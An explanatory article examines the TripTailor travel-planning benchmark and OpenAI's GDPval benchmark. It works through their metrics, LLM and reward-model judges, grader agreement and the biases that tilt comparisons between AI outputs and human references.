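A good itinerary groups nearby sights on the same day. There's no obvious cut-off between an efficient route and a wasteful one, so Shen and colleagues report route length separately and don't use it to pass or fail a plan.

They start with the distance between each pair of consecutive stops. For a day k with M_k stops, there are M_k − 1 such legs. The formula averages the legs within each day and then averages the n days:

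D_avg = (1/n) × Σ_k [ (sum of the leg distances on day k) / (M_k − 1) ]

The route distance ratio compares the generated plan with the real one:

ratio = D_avg of the generated plan / D_avg of the real plan

Suppose the real Chongqing plan has legs of 4 and 2 km on the first day, 3, 5 and 1 km on the second, and a single leg of 6 km on the third. The daily averages are 3, 3 and 6 km, and their mean, D_avg, is 4 km. The agent's plan has legs of 8 and 12 km, then 9, 3 and 6 km, then 8 km. Its daily averages are 10, 6 and 8 km, so its D_avg is 8 km. The ratio is 2, meaning that the agent's plan has twice the average distance between stops by this measure.

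The distances are straight lines between coordinates, so they ignore obstacles such as a river without a bridge. More importantly, the formula measures the average length of a leg, not the length of the whole route. If the agent added a café 200 metres from the last stop on day three, that day's average would fall from 8 km to 4.1 km and the ratio from 2 to about 1.7, although the traveller would go slightly further. Filling gaps in the real plans with nearby restaurants may have shortened their average leg in the same way.

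The published ratios also seem to have been calculated for each trip and then averaged. The average leg was 17.1 km in GPT-4o's plans and 7.3 km in the real plans, a ratio of about 2.3, but the reported ratio is 3.3. Averaging the ratios of individual trips can give a much higher figure because a compact real trip, with only a kilometre or two between stops, can produce a very large ratio.

### Two language models as judges

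TripTailor compares the generated plan with the real one in its personalization layer. Two kinds of judge make this comparison, both using the plan's text rather than the structured list that the script uses.

The first is a pair of LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which the benchmark also tests. Each judge receives the request and both plans, labelled only as Plan A and Plan B. Its instructions cover the variety and depth of the experiences, the pace, the food, the hotel, the transport and the use of the budget. It writes an analysis of both plans, then rates each from 1 to 5. A 5 means the itinerary exceeds expectations and suits every preference, a 3 means it meets basic requirements but feels generic, and a 1 means it has nothing to do with the request.

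This mixes pairwise comparison with absolute scoring, because the judge sees the plans side by side but rates each one. The plan with the higher rating wins.

A language model's ratings can depend on which plan comes first, so the researchers alternate the order and average the results. They use two different models for a similar reason, in the hope that the quirks of one will matter less. Suppose that each judge reads the Chongqing plans in both orders and gives these ratings:

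| Judge | Order | Real plan | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Real plan first | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Agent's plan first | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Real plan first | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Agent's plan first | 4 | 5 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o gives a 5 to whichever plan comes first and a 4 to the other, so its bias toward the first position cancels out when the two orders are averaged. DeepSeek-V3 scores the real plan higher in one order and scores the two plans equally in the other. On average, the real plan wins by half a point.

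The judges' instructions on money don't quite match the scripted checks. Judges are told to view a slightly higher cost favorably if it pays for premium experiences, and to mark down a plan that gives up such experiences just to save money. The script fails any plan that exceeds the budget. An agent that went over budget by spending 3,700 yuan on a wonderful trip to Chongqing could get straight 5s from the judges and still fail the rationality layer.

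### A reward model trained on pairs of real trips

The second judge is a reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples to give each output a single score. Shen and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. It scores one plan at a time, so the order of the plans can't affect the scores. It gives no reasons for its scores, but the researchers accept this because they expect it to pick up finer differences in what users want.

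To train it, the researchers needed pairs of itineraries in which one was better for a given request than the other. They built these pairs without asking anyone to choose. The better itinerary, or positive, is the one the request was written from. The worse one, or negative, belongs to a different request that closely resembles the first and has the same departure city, destination and length.

TripTailor measures resemblance with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection, so "museum" might count for a lot and "trip" for almost nothing. For the Chongqing request, the negative could be another three-day tour from Beijing that also includes old streets and spicy food, but has a packed schedule and a luxury hotel.

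If x is the request, y_c the positive itinerary, y_r the negative one and r(x, y) the model's score for an itinerary, training minimises

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ]

where E is the average over all the pairs and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ gives the probability that the positive itinerary wins, and the loss is small when that probability is high. If both itineraries get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the positive one is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model to widen the gap in the right direction, and most strongly for the pairs that it gets badly wrong.

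*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with people's preferences, presents this loss as the standard one for reward models. In the book, y_c is the answer that a person preferred, whereas TripTailor's label comes from how the data were made, and a traveller might well have liked the other tour better. Both itineraries in each training pair are real, so none was planned by an agent. The reward model learns to tell which of two agency tours a request describes, but TripTailor uses it for a rather different task, deciding whether an agent's plan is better than a real one.

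Suppose it gives the real Chongqing plan a score of 1.3 and the agent's plan 1.6. The gap of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 57% that the agent's plan is better. The benchmark counts this as a win, just as it would with a gap of 3.

### The final surpassing rate

Shen and colleagues report a personalization surpassing rate for each kind of judge, which is the share of generated plans that it puts above the real ones. This rate ignores the seven checks, so a delightful itinerary with an imaginary hotel can count as a win. The headline figure, the final surpassing rate, combines all three layers:

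final surpassing rate = plans that pass all seven checks and that the LLM judges or the reward model put above the real plan / all requests

The agent's Chongqing plan passed the checks. The LLM judges scored the real plan higher, 4.5 to 4.0, but the reward model scored the agent's plan higher. A higher score from either one is enough, so the agent's plan counts as surpassing the real one. The length of its route doesn't affect this result. If dinner on the last night had cost 110 yuan a person, ten more than the traveller wanted to pay, the plan would have failed the checks and would not have counted as surpassing the real one.

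To count toward the rate, a plan must pass all the checks, but only one of the two kinds of judge has to prefer it. The rate therefore can't exceed the share of plans that pass all the checks, however much the judges like the rest. If each kind of judge prefers the agent's plan on 15% of requests, at least one prefers it on 15% to 30% of requests, depending on how often the two agree. The researchers chose this rule because it agreed better with their own manual ranking of a sample of plans than either judge did alone.

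It also raises the final surpassing rate expected from an agent whose plans are exactly as good as the real ones. If those plans always pass the checks, each judge would favour them half the time. If the judges' choices are also independent, at least one judge would favour the agent 75% of the time. A final surpassing rate of 50% would then suggest that the agent's plans were worse than the real ones, or that they often failed the checks.

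Shen and colleagues don't specify how ties are counted. They describe the rate as showing how well generated plans "match or outperform" real ones, but their definition requires the generated plan to score higher. The metric's name and the wording of the rule both suggest that a tie doesn't count as a win. The reward model will hardly ever produce a tie, because its scores aren't whole numbers, but ties can easily occur when a few ratings from 1 to 5 are averaged.

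## What TripTailor found, and what tilts its comparison

TripTailor's best-known result is that fewer than 10% of the itineraries from leading language models reached human level. Shen and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024, so the figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. It also doesn't separate itineraries that failed a fixed check from those that lost to the real trip.

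### Passing the checks and beating the real trip

| Planner | Final pass rate | Final surpassing rate | Share of passing plans that also surpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% | 51% |
| Workflow (GPT-4o mini) | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

The first three wrote a whole plan in one go from the options supplied. The workflow is the researchers' own step-by-step baseline, which ran on a smaller, weaker model.

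GPT-4o passed the checks about 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, yet the two beat the real trip about equally often. The workflow passed three times as often as GPT-4o, but roughly three quarters of its passing plans lost to the real trip. A pass rate can't show this, because a dull but valid itinerary and an excellent one both count as passes.

A plan wins if either of the two kinds of judge prefers it, so an agent exactly as good as the agency would win between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on how often the judges agree. DeepSeek-V3's 54% share therefore doesn't mean that its valid plans were better than the agency's.

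Most of the workflow's gain came from more plans passing the checks. When GPT-4o mini planned without the workflow, at most 6.7% of its plans passed and 1.0% surpassed the real trip. The workflow multiplied the pass rate by at least nine, and the share of passing plans that also surpassed the real trip by at most 1.7.

The checks also disqualified most of the agents' wins. The reward model alone preferred 22.3% of GPT-4o's plans to the real ones, but only 7.5% still counted as wins after the checks. About two thirds of GPT-4o's winning plans therefore broke a rule, often the one on meal prices. Only 44% of GPT-4o's plans kept every meal in the requested price range, although 77% stayed within the budget. The workflow can search for restaurants by price, and 98.6% of its plans passed the meal-price check. 22% of o1-mini's plans contained something that didn't match the database, often because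 it had mixed up categories, such as by listing a restaurant as an attraction.

Shen and colleagues argue that a travel plan slightly over budget can still be very good, and that constraints should be flexible. But they treat the same constraints as absolute when they calculate their final surpassing rate.

### Three agents too close to rank

With 703 requests, a surpassing rate of 7.5% has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. The 95% confidence intervals are 5.6% to 9.4% for GPT-4o, 5.8% to 9.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.2% to 11.6% for o1-mini. Only the workflow's interval, 13.5% to 18.9%, does not overlap with the others.

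On whole itineraries, o1-mini won 66 times and GPT-4o won 53 times. If we treat the two results as independent, the 1.9-point gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. A paired test would be more sensitive because both agents answered the same requests, but o1-mini's lead would be significant at the usual threshold only if it also won on at least 38 of the 53 requests GPT-4o won.

The results also differed by trip length, which the totals don't show. On trips of two or three days, o1-mini surpassed the real plan 16.1% of the time and GPT-4o 10.2%. On longer trips GPT-4o did better, at 4.9% to o1-mini's 2.6%, though those figures rest on only 17 and 9 wins.

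### Longer routes, slightly lower ratings

The real trips beat the agents' plans most clearly on the distance between stops, which the surpassing rate doesn't include. That distance averaged 17 to 18 km in all three agents' plans and 7.3 km in the real trips. Between attractions alone, it averaged about 16 to 17 km in the agents' plans and 5.8 km in the real trips.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of space. But the agents' list of attractions seems to have contained no coordinates, and the workflow, which does use map positions, did much better, with a route distance ratio of 1.8 against 4.0 for the same model planning without the workflow. Much of the gap may therefore come from missing map data, which a deployed travel agent would have.

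The agents' plans look closer to the real ones in the ratings from 1 to 5 than in the win rates. Real plans averaged 4.19 and o1-mini's averaged 3.68, on a scale where 4 means that an itinerary largely meets the traveller's needs. An o1-mini plan was typically a little worse than the real one, and plans that usually lose, even narrowly, have a low win rate.

### The judges reverse the order

| Planner | Preferred by the LLM judges | Preferred by the reward model |
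|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| o1-mini | 23.2% | 12.4% |

The LLM judges preferred o1-mini's plans to the real ones almost twice as often as they preferred GPT-4o's. The reward model preferred GPT-4o's plans to the real ones more often than it preferred o1-mini's. Each gap is about ten percentage points, or about five times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain the reversal, and the two kinds of judge respond to different things in a plan.

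The LLM judges and the reward model also diverge as trips get longer. The LLM judges preferred 17.8% of GPT-4o's plans for easy trips and 8.0% for hard ones, while the reward model preferred 18.4% and 26.4%. The pattern is the same for DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini. This may be because the researchers trained the reward model on texts of at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and a detailed plan for a week could exceed that. The results don't show whether this is the cause.

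### Checking the judges against people

Shen and colleagues also ranked 100 randomly chosen plans from the three agents by hand. They report two figures for each way of judging. Precision is the share of a judge's wins that people also counted as wins. Recall is the share of people's wins that the judge also found. The either-judge rule, which TripTailor uses, had a precision of 61.29% and a recall of 90.48%. Dividing one by the other shows how generous it is:

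recall / precision = (shared wins / people's wins) / (shared wins / rule's wins) = rule's wins / people's wins ≈ 1.48

On this sample, the rule gave the agents about half again as many wins as people did.

The smallest whole-number counts that fit the percentages are 21 wins according to people and 31 according to the rule, with 19 in common. These counts are consistent with the main results, where the LLM judges preferred an average of 19.5% of the three agents' plans and the reward model 18.5%. The last row of the table follows from the other three, and TripTailor doesn't use that rule.

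| Who has to prefer the agent's plan | Wins | People agreed | People's wins missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 18 | 13 | 8 | 72.22% | 61.90% |
| Reward model | 19 | 11 | 10 | 57.89% | 52.38% |
| Either one | 31 | 19 | 2 | 61.29% | 90.48% |
| Both | 6 | 5 | 16 | 83% | 24% |

The researchers chose the either-judge rule because it had the highest F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall (72.92%, against 66.62% for the LLM judges alone). F1 is a sensible way to choose a tool for finding individual good plans, but for estimating a win rate, it matters more that false wins and missed wins cancel out. The LLM judges alone had 5 false wins and missed 8, so they counted 18 wins where people counted 21. The rule had 12 false wins and missed 2, so it counted 31, ten more than people did.

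If the same excess applied to the main results, the surpassing rates of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini would fall to about 5.1%, 5.3% and 6.4%. This correction is rough because, with only 31 wins, the 95% interval for the rule's precision runs from about 44% to 78%, and the excess may differ among plans that pass the checks.

The rule's verdict matched people's on 86 of the 100 plans, compared with 79 for a judge that always chose the real plan. LLM judges do worse when neither plan is the obvious favourite. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, successors to TripTailor's two judges, on pairs of generated plans that had all passed a feasibility check. Each model agreed with travel experts on only 54.46% of pairs. Qu and colleagues also list TripTailor as lacking expert validation, and Shen's team doesn't say who ranked the 100 plans.

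### When the request comes from the reference

A language model wrote each of TripTailor's requests by looking at the real itinerary, which gives that itinerary an advantage unrelated to how well it was planned. This is probably TripTailor's largest bias, and the ranking by hand can't reveal it because the people doing the ranking presumably read the same requests as the models.

Normally a traveller says what they want first, and a planner may then misjudge some of it. The planner might, for example, send someone who has a bad knee or gets seasick on a Chongqing tour with steep old streets and a river cruise. In TripTailor, the request mentions old streets because the real tour includes them, and it never mentions a bad knee. The real plan can therefore hardly miss anything the traveller asked for, while the agent has to guess which sights a phrase like "local history" refers to.

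The meal price range and the budget also come from the real plan, so that plan automatically fits both. More than half of GPT-4o's plans failed on meal prices. But the request states the range, and the workflow shows that a program can keep to it with little trouble.

The Bradley-Terry model illustrates how much such an advantage could matter. Suppose an agent and an agency plan equally well, but the close fit to the request adds one unit of quality to the agency's plan. The agent's win rate then falls from 50% to 27%. If the fit adds two units, the win rate falls to 12%, and a reader might conclude that the agent is a poor planner.

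TripTailor doesn't directly measure the size of this effect, but a later paper contains a strong hint. In *TourPlanner*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a slightly larger reward model on TripTailor's pairs, each made up of the itinerary behind a request and another real tour of the same city and length. The itinerary behind the request typically scored about +10 and the other tour about −10. By the formula used in training, a gap of 20 means the itinerary behind the request wins all but about two times in a billion.

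Both are real tours that agencies sold, so the model can't be detecting the difference between human and machine planning. The request must contain clear traces of the tour it came from. The gap may be smaller for tours that weren't in the model's training data, and the original reward model chose an agent's plan fairly often, so these traces don't determine the result of every comparison.

The reward model is also biased, because it learned from these pairs to reward a kind of fit that the real plan always has. The researchers' quality control strengthens the bias, since it removed plans that matched their requests badly.

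The choice of trips also makes the human plans harder to beat. The real tours already had high ratings, and the researchers then repaired or discarded the flawed ones, but they did no such editing on the agents' plans. This is a legitimate standard, but "human level" here means a popular commercial tour that has been through several rounds of checking, and most people planning their own holiday would probably fall short of it too.

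### Help for the agents

Some features of the benchmark favour the generated plan. Only the either-judge rule's effect can be measured from the researchers' data, and it gives generated plans about 48% too many wins on the sample.

The agents also receive a list of options that includes every place in the real plan. An average city has about 140 attractions, so if the 50 on the list were drawn at random, each attraction in the real plan would have only about a 36% chance of being included. The list spares the agents from having to find good places, which is a large part of the work. When Wang and colleagues tested how well systems could find the real plan's hotels, restaurants and attractions for themselves, TripTailor's workflow running on GPT-4o found 27.83% of them, and the researchers' own search method found 42.26%.

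The list helps the agent but also limits it, because most of the other options are random. An agency could choose from the whole city, but the agent can't pick a better museum if the random selection left it out. The workflow had to find its own options and still had the highest surpassing rate, so the list wasn't decisive.

The comparison also favors the agents because it penalizes detours very little. The LLM judges' instructions on transport mostly cover journeys to and from the city, and leave out the distance between stops. A judge would have to know Chongqing well to notice that a plan crosses it four times in a day.

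### Effects that could go either way

Each request has only one real tour to compare with the agents' plans. A different tour might have been easier or harder to beat, but much of that noise should average out over 703 requests. The more serious problem is that nobody can tell how often one real tour would beat another. If a second agency's tour won only 15% of the time against the tour behind the request, an agent that won 13% of the time would be almost as good as an agency. Researchers could test this with TripTailor's existing data by entering other real tours in place of the agents' plans.

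The "human" plan is partly software-generated. The researchers added journeys and restaurants to it, which probably weakens it because the agency might have chosen better ones. A language model also rewrote the plan, which probably helps it because the result may read better than the original listing. The net effect is unknown.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 judged the plans and also wrote some of them, so they may have favoured their own. However, o1-mini, which wasn't a judge, had the highest rate with the LLM judges, 23.2%, just ahead of DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o far behind both. This is only weak evidence against a large self-preference effect, because the published rates average the two judges and o1-mini's plans may have been better. Self-preference could also help the real plans, if one of the judges was the model that rewrote them.

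Shen and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They accept that language models and reward models bring bias and made-up details into the judging. To reduce these problems, they use two LLM judges, alternate the order of the plans and check a sample by hand. They also say that their requests reflect what language models tend to write more than what travellers ask for, and that real planning usually starts with a vaguer request and takes several rounds of conversation. They note that the benchmark covers only trips in China.

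Their measures deal mainly with errors in the judging. Even a perfect judge would favour a plan if the request had been derived from it. The only remedy is to collect the request first and then have a person and an agent each plan the trip from it.

### Runs with newer models

No one appears to have published a TripTailor run with any of the leading models of 2026. TriFlow reached its 97.7% pass rate with GPT-4o mini, the same model used in the workflow that passed 63.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues achieved this by using fixed rules to build the trip's outline and the language model only to fill in the details. The original checks are therefore nearly solved, even with a small model from 2024, and can no longer distinguish between good planners. How TriFlow's plans compare with the real trips remains unknown.

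Wang and colleagues report surpassing rates for their own system, TourPlanner, and for models from 2025. TourPlanner uses several agents with different priorities, such as culture, food or cost, to draft each day of the trip and score each other's drafts. A language model merges the best three drafts, and a second model, trained with rewards for meeting the checks and for quality, revises the finished plan.

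| Planner | Final pass rate | Final surpassing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning directly | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, planning directly | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 in TripTailor's workflow | 26.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o in TourPlanner, before revision | 53.7% | 26.3% |
| TourPlanner with trained reviser | 56.1% | 30.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the original ones. Gemini 3 Pro is the only judge, so the either-judge rule no longer inflates the results. To pass, a plan must also fit opening hours and have a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the real one. The definition of surpassing includes matching the real plan, so ties may count as wins. GPT-4o's pass rate is 6.7% here and was 21.5% in the original tests. Its route distance ratio also rose from 3.3 to 5.98. Neither the new judge nor the stricter pass rule can explain that rise, so something about the planning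 must have been different.

In this one set of results, the method matters more than the model. GPT-4o surpassed the real trip seven times as often inside TourPlanner as it did when planning directly. DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better than GPT-4o when both planned directly, but inside TourPlanner it surpassed the real trip 25.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

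The limit on route length is now the hardest check for TourPlanner, the best system. Of its final plans, 88.7% met every other condition, and about a third of all its plans failed only because their routes were too long. This check also makes the pass rate depend partly on the human plan, so the pass rate isn't a purely absolute score.

TourPlanner's revision step again shows that the pass rate and the surpassing rate can move in opposite directions. Before revision, 54% to 56% of its plans passed the checks and 20% to 26% surpassed the real trip, depending on the model. When a language model without the special training revised the drafts, the pass rate fell to 47.1% but the surpassing rate rose to 29.0%, so a developer who looked only at the checks would have rejected this reviser. The training then raised the pass rate by nine points but the surpassing rate by only 1.2 points.

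*Trip+* ran a related test on more recent models, without human plans as a reference. It used a language model to simulate the traveller's experience of each trip, including how tired they would get. Across 18 models, it found that the plans were often feasible but exhausting, and far from the preferences in the traveller's profile.

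## GDPval: professionals compare AI work with a colleague's

In GDPval, professionals write the requests and make the reference deliverables, and other professionals from the same occupation compare these with an AI agent's work. TripTailor, by contrast, uses language models to write the requests and judge the plans. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The benchmark covers plans, such as nursing care plans, and many other kinds of work, including legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide decks.

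### One task, from request to finished file

One task is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a house, and the concierge has to write a procedure for booking these stays. The concierge is given two Word documents, one listing the steps and the other with screenshots. The finished procedure must be a PDF that is easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for print and screen.

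GDPval has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each of 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label each of an occupation's activities as digital or physical, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if digital activities made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified, with 64%.

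Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, but the tasks cover only part of each job. They leave out manual work, work that requires proprietary software, conversations with colleagues, and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. A 50% win rate on the concierge tasks therefore doesn't mean an agent could do half of a concierge's job.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and about 10% of applicants got through. Each professional wrote a request based on their own work and supplied the deliverable. OpenAI's launch article, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes the deliverables as real work or similar work made for the benchmark.

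In GDPval, the same person wrote the request and made the reference, so the reference is unlikely to be based on a misreading of the request. This gives it an advantage over the agents' work, and TripTailor's real itineraries have a similar one. GDPval reduces this advantage by having people review each task five times on average, and one reviewer checks that a colleague could do the job with the material supplied. Graders later rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. However, the reviews may also have improved the human deliverables, while the agents get no feedback.

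An agent's score also depends on how much the request explains. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions because it struggled to work out the missing context, which professionals often have to do when they start a real task.

### More than an hour per comparison

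The published comparisons with people use a public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader sees the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request and writes down the reasons. The grader can rank the agent's work as better than the human's, as good, or worse. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

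Three attempts per task and three graders per attempt help separate variation in an agent's work from disagreement between graders. An agent might produce a good booking guide once and a broken file the next time, and two concierges might disagree about the same guide. But each task has only one human deliverable, so the results don't show how much a professional's work varies.

At an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take one person about a year of full-time work and cost about $79,000 at the minimum rate of $40 an hour. OpenAI provides an automated grader for the public tasks but doesn't treat it as a full substitute for experts.

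### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a score H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the agent's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders of the same output, the agreement is:

agreement = E[ 1 − |H1 − H2| ]

where E is the average over pairs of graders. Two graders who give the same verdict score 1, a tie and a win score 0.5, and a win and a loss score 0. Suppose three concierges grade one version of the booking guide, and two prefer it to the human's while the third calls a tie. The three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.67. If the verdicts were a win, a tie and a loss, the average would be 0.33.

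Across the outputs that more than one person graded, the average agreement score was 70.8%. Two graders choosing between a win and a loss at random would score 50%, or 56% if they could also choose a tie. The professionals scored clearly above chance, but they still often disagreed.

The formula can make agreement look high when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time. If two graders each gave it a win on a random 12.5% of outputs and a loss on the rest, they would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably true, but some of the agreement is due to chance.

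The calculation for TripScore's travel experts also works here, in a simpler form without ties. If a grader picks the better output with probability r, two graders agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

and setting this to 70.8% gives r = 82%. On these assumptions, an agent whose work was always better than the professional's would win only 82% of comparisons.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

OpenAI tested seven models at launch. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores rose quickly over the next seven months, so these results are out of date.

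| Model | Published | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Best model on the ICLR poster | 2026 | about 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The second figure comes from Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*, the third from the poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, and the April figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

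All these figures count ties as successes. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won, however many of the rest were ties. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of its comparisons were ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, says the public leaderboard lists outright wins separately, but OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 has only the combined figure.

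The top scores in April are too close to rank. If OpenAI kept the launch design, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% has a standard error of 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on how much the nine verdicts on each task agree. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is only 1.9 points. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than the ordinary version, at 82.3%, which also suggests that such small gaps mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 17.6 points, a gap too large to be chance.

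OpenAI appears to have stopped reporting this comparison for its main releases. The only GDPval results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) are from GDPval-AA, a model-judged version that gives Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* sets its scale by fixing one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points, so its ratings don't show how often a model beats a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of a stronger model, has no GDPval score in its tables, and the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given none.

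The April figures therefore seem to be the newest comparison with professionals. Today's models would probably score higher, but perhaps not by much. If graders disagreed as often as they did at launch, an agent whose work was always better would win about 82% of the time, and GPT-5.5 already wins or ties 84.9% of the time. A win rate above 82% is possible, because graders should agree more often when one output is much better. But since graders do disagree, some of GPT-5.5's remaining losses may be grading errors.

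### Why graders preferred the human's work

A language model sorted the graders' written reasons into categories. The table shows the category totals for four of the launch models, as shares of each model's 1,980 comparisons.

| Main reason for the loss | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Didn't follow the instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
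| Broken formatting or unusable file | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

For the golf club's booking guide, a wrong step would be a factual error, leaving out the screenshots would be a failure to follow instructions, and text running off the page would be broken formatting. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of comparisons and Grok in 6.0%, compared with less than 2% for the other two. A script could have caught many of these failures. Missing content, which was just as common a reason for Gemini and more common for the other three, would have been harder to catch because somebody would first have to list what each document should contain.

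These categories cover a minority of the losses. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the categories in its column add up to 14.8%, so more than 70% of its losses have no category. In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they left the label blank when a grader's reasoning was unclear. Graders may have based many of these decisions on an overall impression that is hard to categorize.

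The sorting also seems to have been unstable. In the first version, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the ICLR version, GPT-5 lost more often because of instructions than formatting, and Claude had the fewest problems with instructions. The large gap separating Gemini and Grok from Claude and GPT-5 appears in both versions, but smaller differences are less reliable.

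The files may have contained more factual errors than the low rate suggests. Each comparison could have only one label, and an error counted only if a grader noticed and mentioned it. A grader could easily have missed a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet, or thought it mattered less than a missing section.

Results also varied by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and every other type except plain text, where GPT-5 did best. Patwardhan and colleagues read this as a sign of Claude's better visual judgement, but warn that the text tasks come from different occupations than the others. They used Claude through Anthropic's own app, partly to test its new tools for creating files, and used OpenAI's models with a web search tool and a code interpreter. Some of the gap may therefore come from the different tools.

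Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### Does a better layout win?

Formatting affects the verdicts, and often it should. The golf club asked for a branded document that its staff could follow, so an ugly or confusing guide would be a worse answer. But a nice layout biases the verdict when it leads a grader to overlook a wrong number.

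One experiment gives a rough idea of how much formatting matters. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to turn every page into an image, look at it and fix what was wrong. The agent then looked at its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

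That is a modest gain for removing such obvious faults, which suggests that graders weren't deciding mainly on appearance. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of formatting, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check that it had followed the instructions. The researchers improved the agent in other ways too, such as having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. A cleaner test would give graders the same content in two layouts, or add an error to the better-looking file and count how many graders caught it.

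Style can also reveal which deliverable came from a machine. OpenAI says in its launch article that the graders did not know which work was AI-generated. But Patwardhan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they removed model names from the filenames and left the text alone, which contained some clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

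A grader who recognised the AI's work might have marked it down out of distrust, or up because it looked impressive for a machine. Nobody knows which effect was larger, or how often graders guessed correctly. The researchers could ask each grader, after the verdict, which deliverable they thought was the AI's. If most guessed right, the comparison wasn't really blind, and the researchers could check whether those graders' verdicts differed from the rest.

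### Grading GPT-5's losses again

A loss means only that a grader preferred the professional's work. To find out how bad GPT-5's losing outputs were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to sort them into four categories.

| Second verdict on a losing output | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable and usable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
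| Catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer | about 3% |
| Better than the human's work | about 23% |

The 48% is the remainder after subtracting the other three percentages from 100%. The second grader therefore considered about 71% of the losing outputs usable, because they were either acceptable or better than the human's.

The 23% may look as if the first graders were unfair to GPT-5, but it is about what ordinary disagreement would produce. Graders disagree 29.2% of the time by the agreement formula. If there are no ties, then in half of these cases, or 14.6% of all pairs, the first grader prefers the human's work and the second prefers the agent's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the expected share of reversals among its losses is

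14.6 / 61 = 24%

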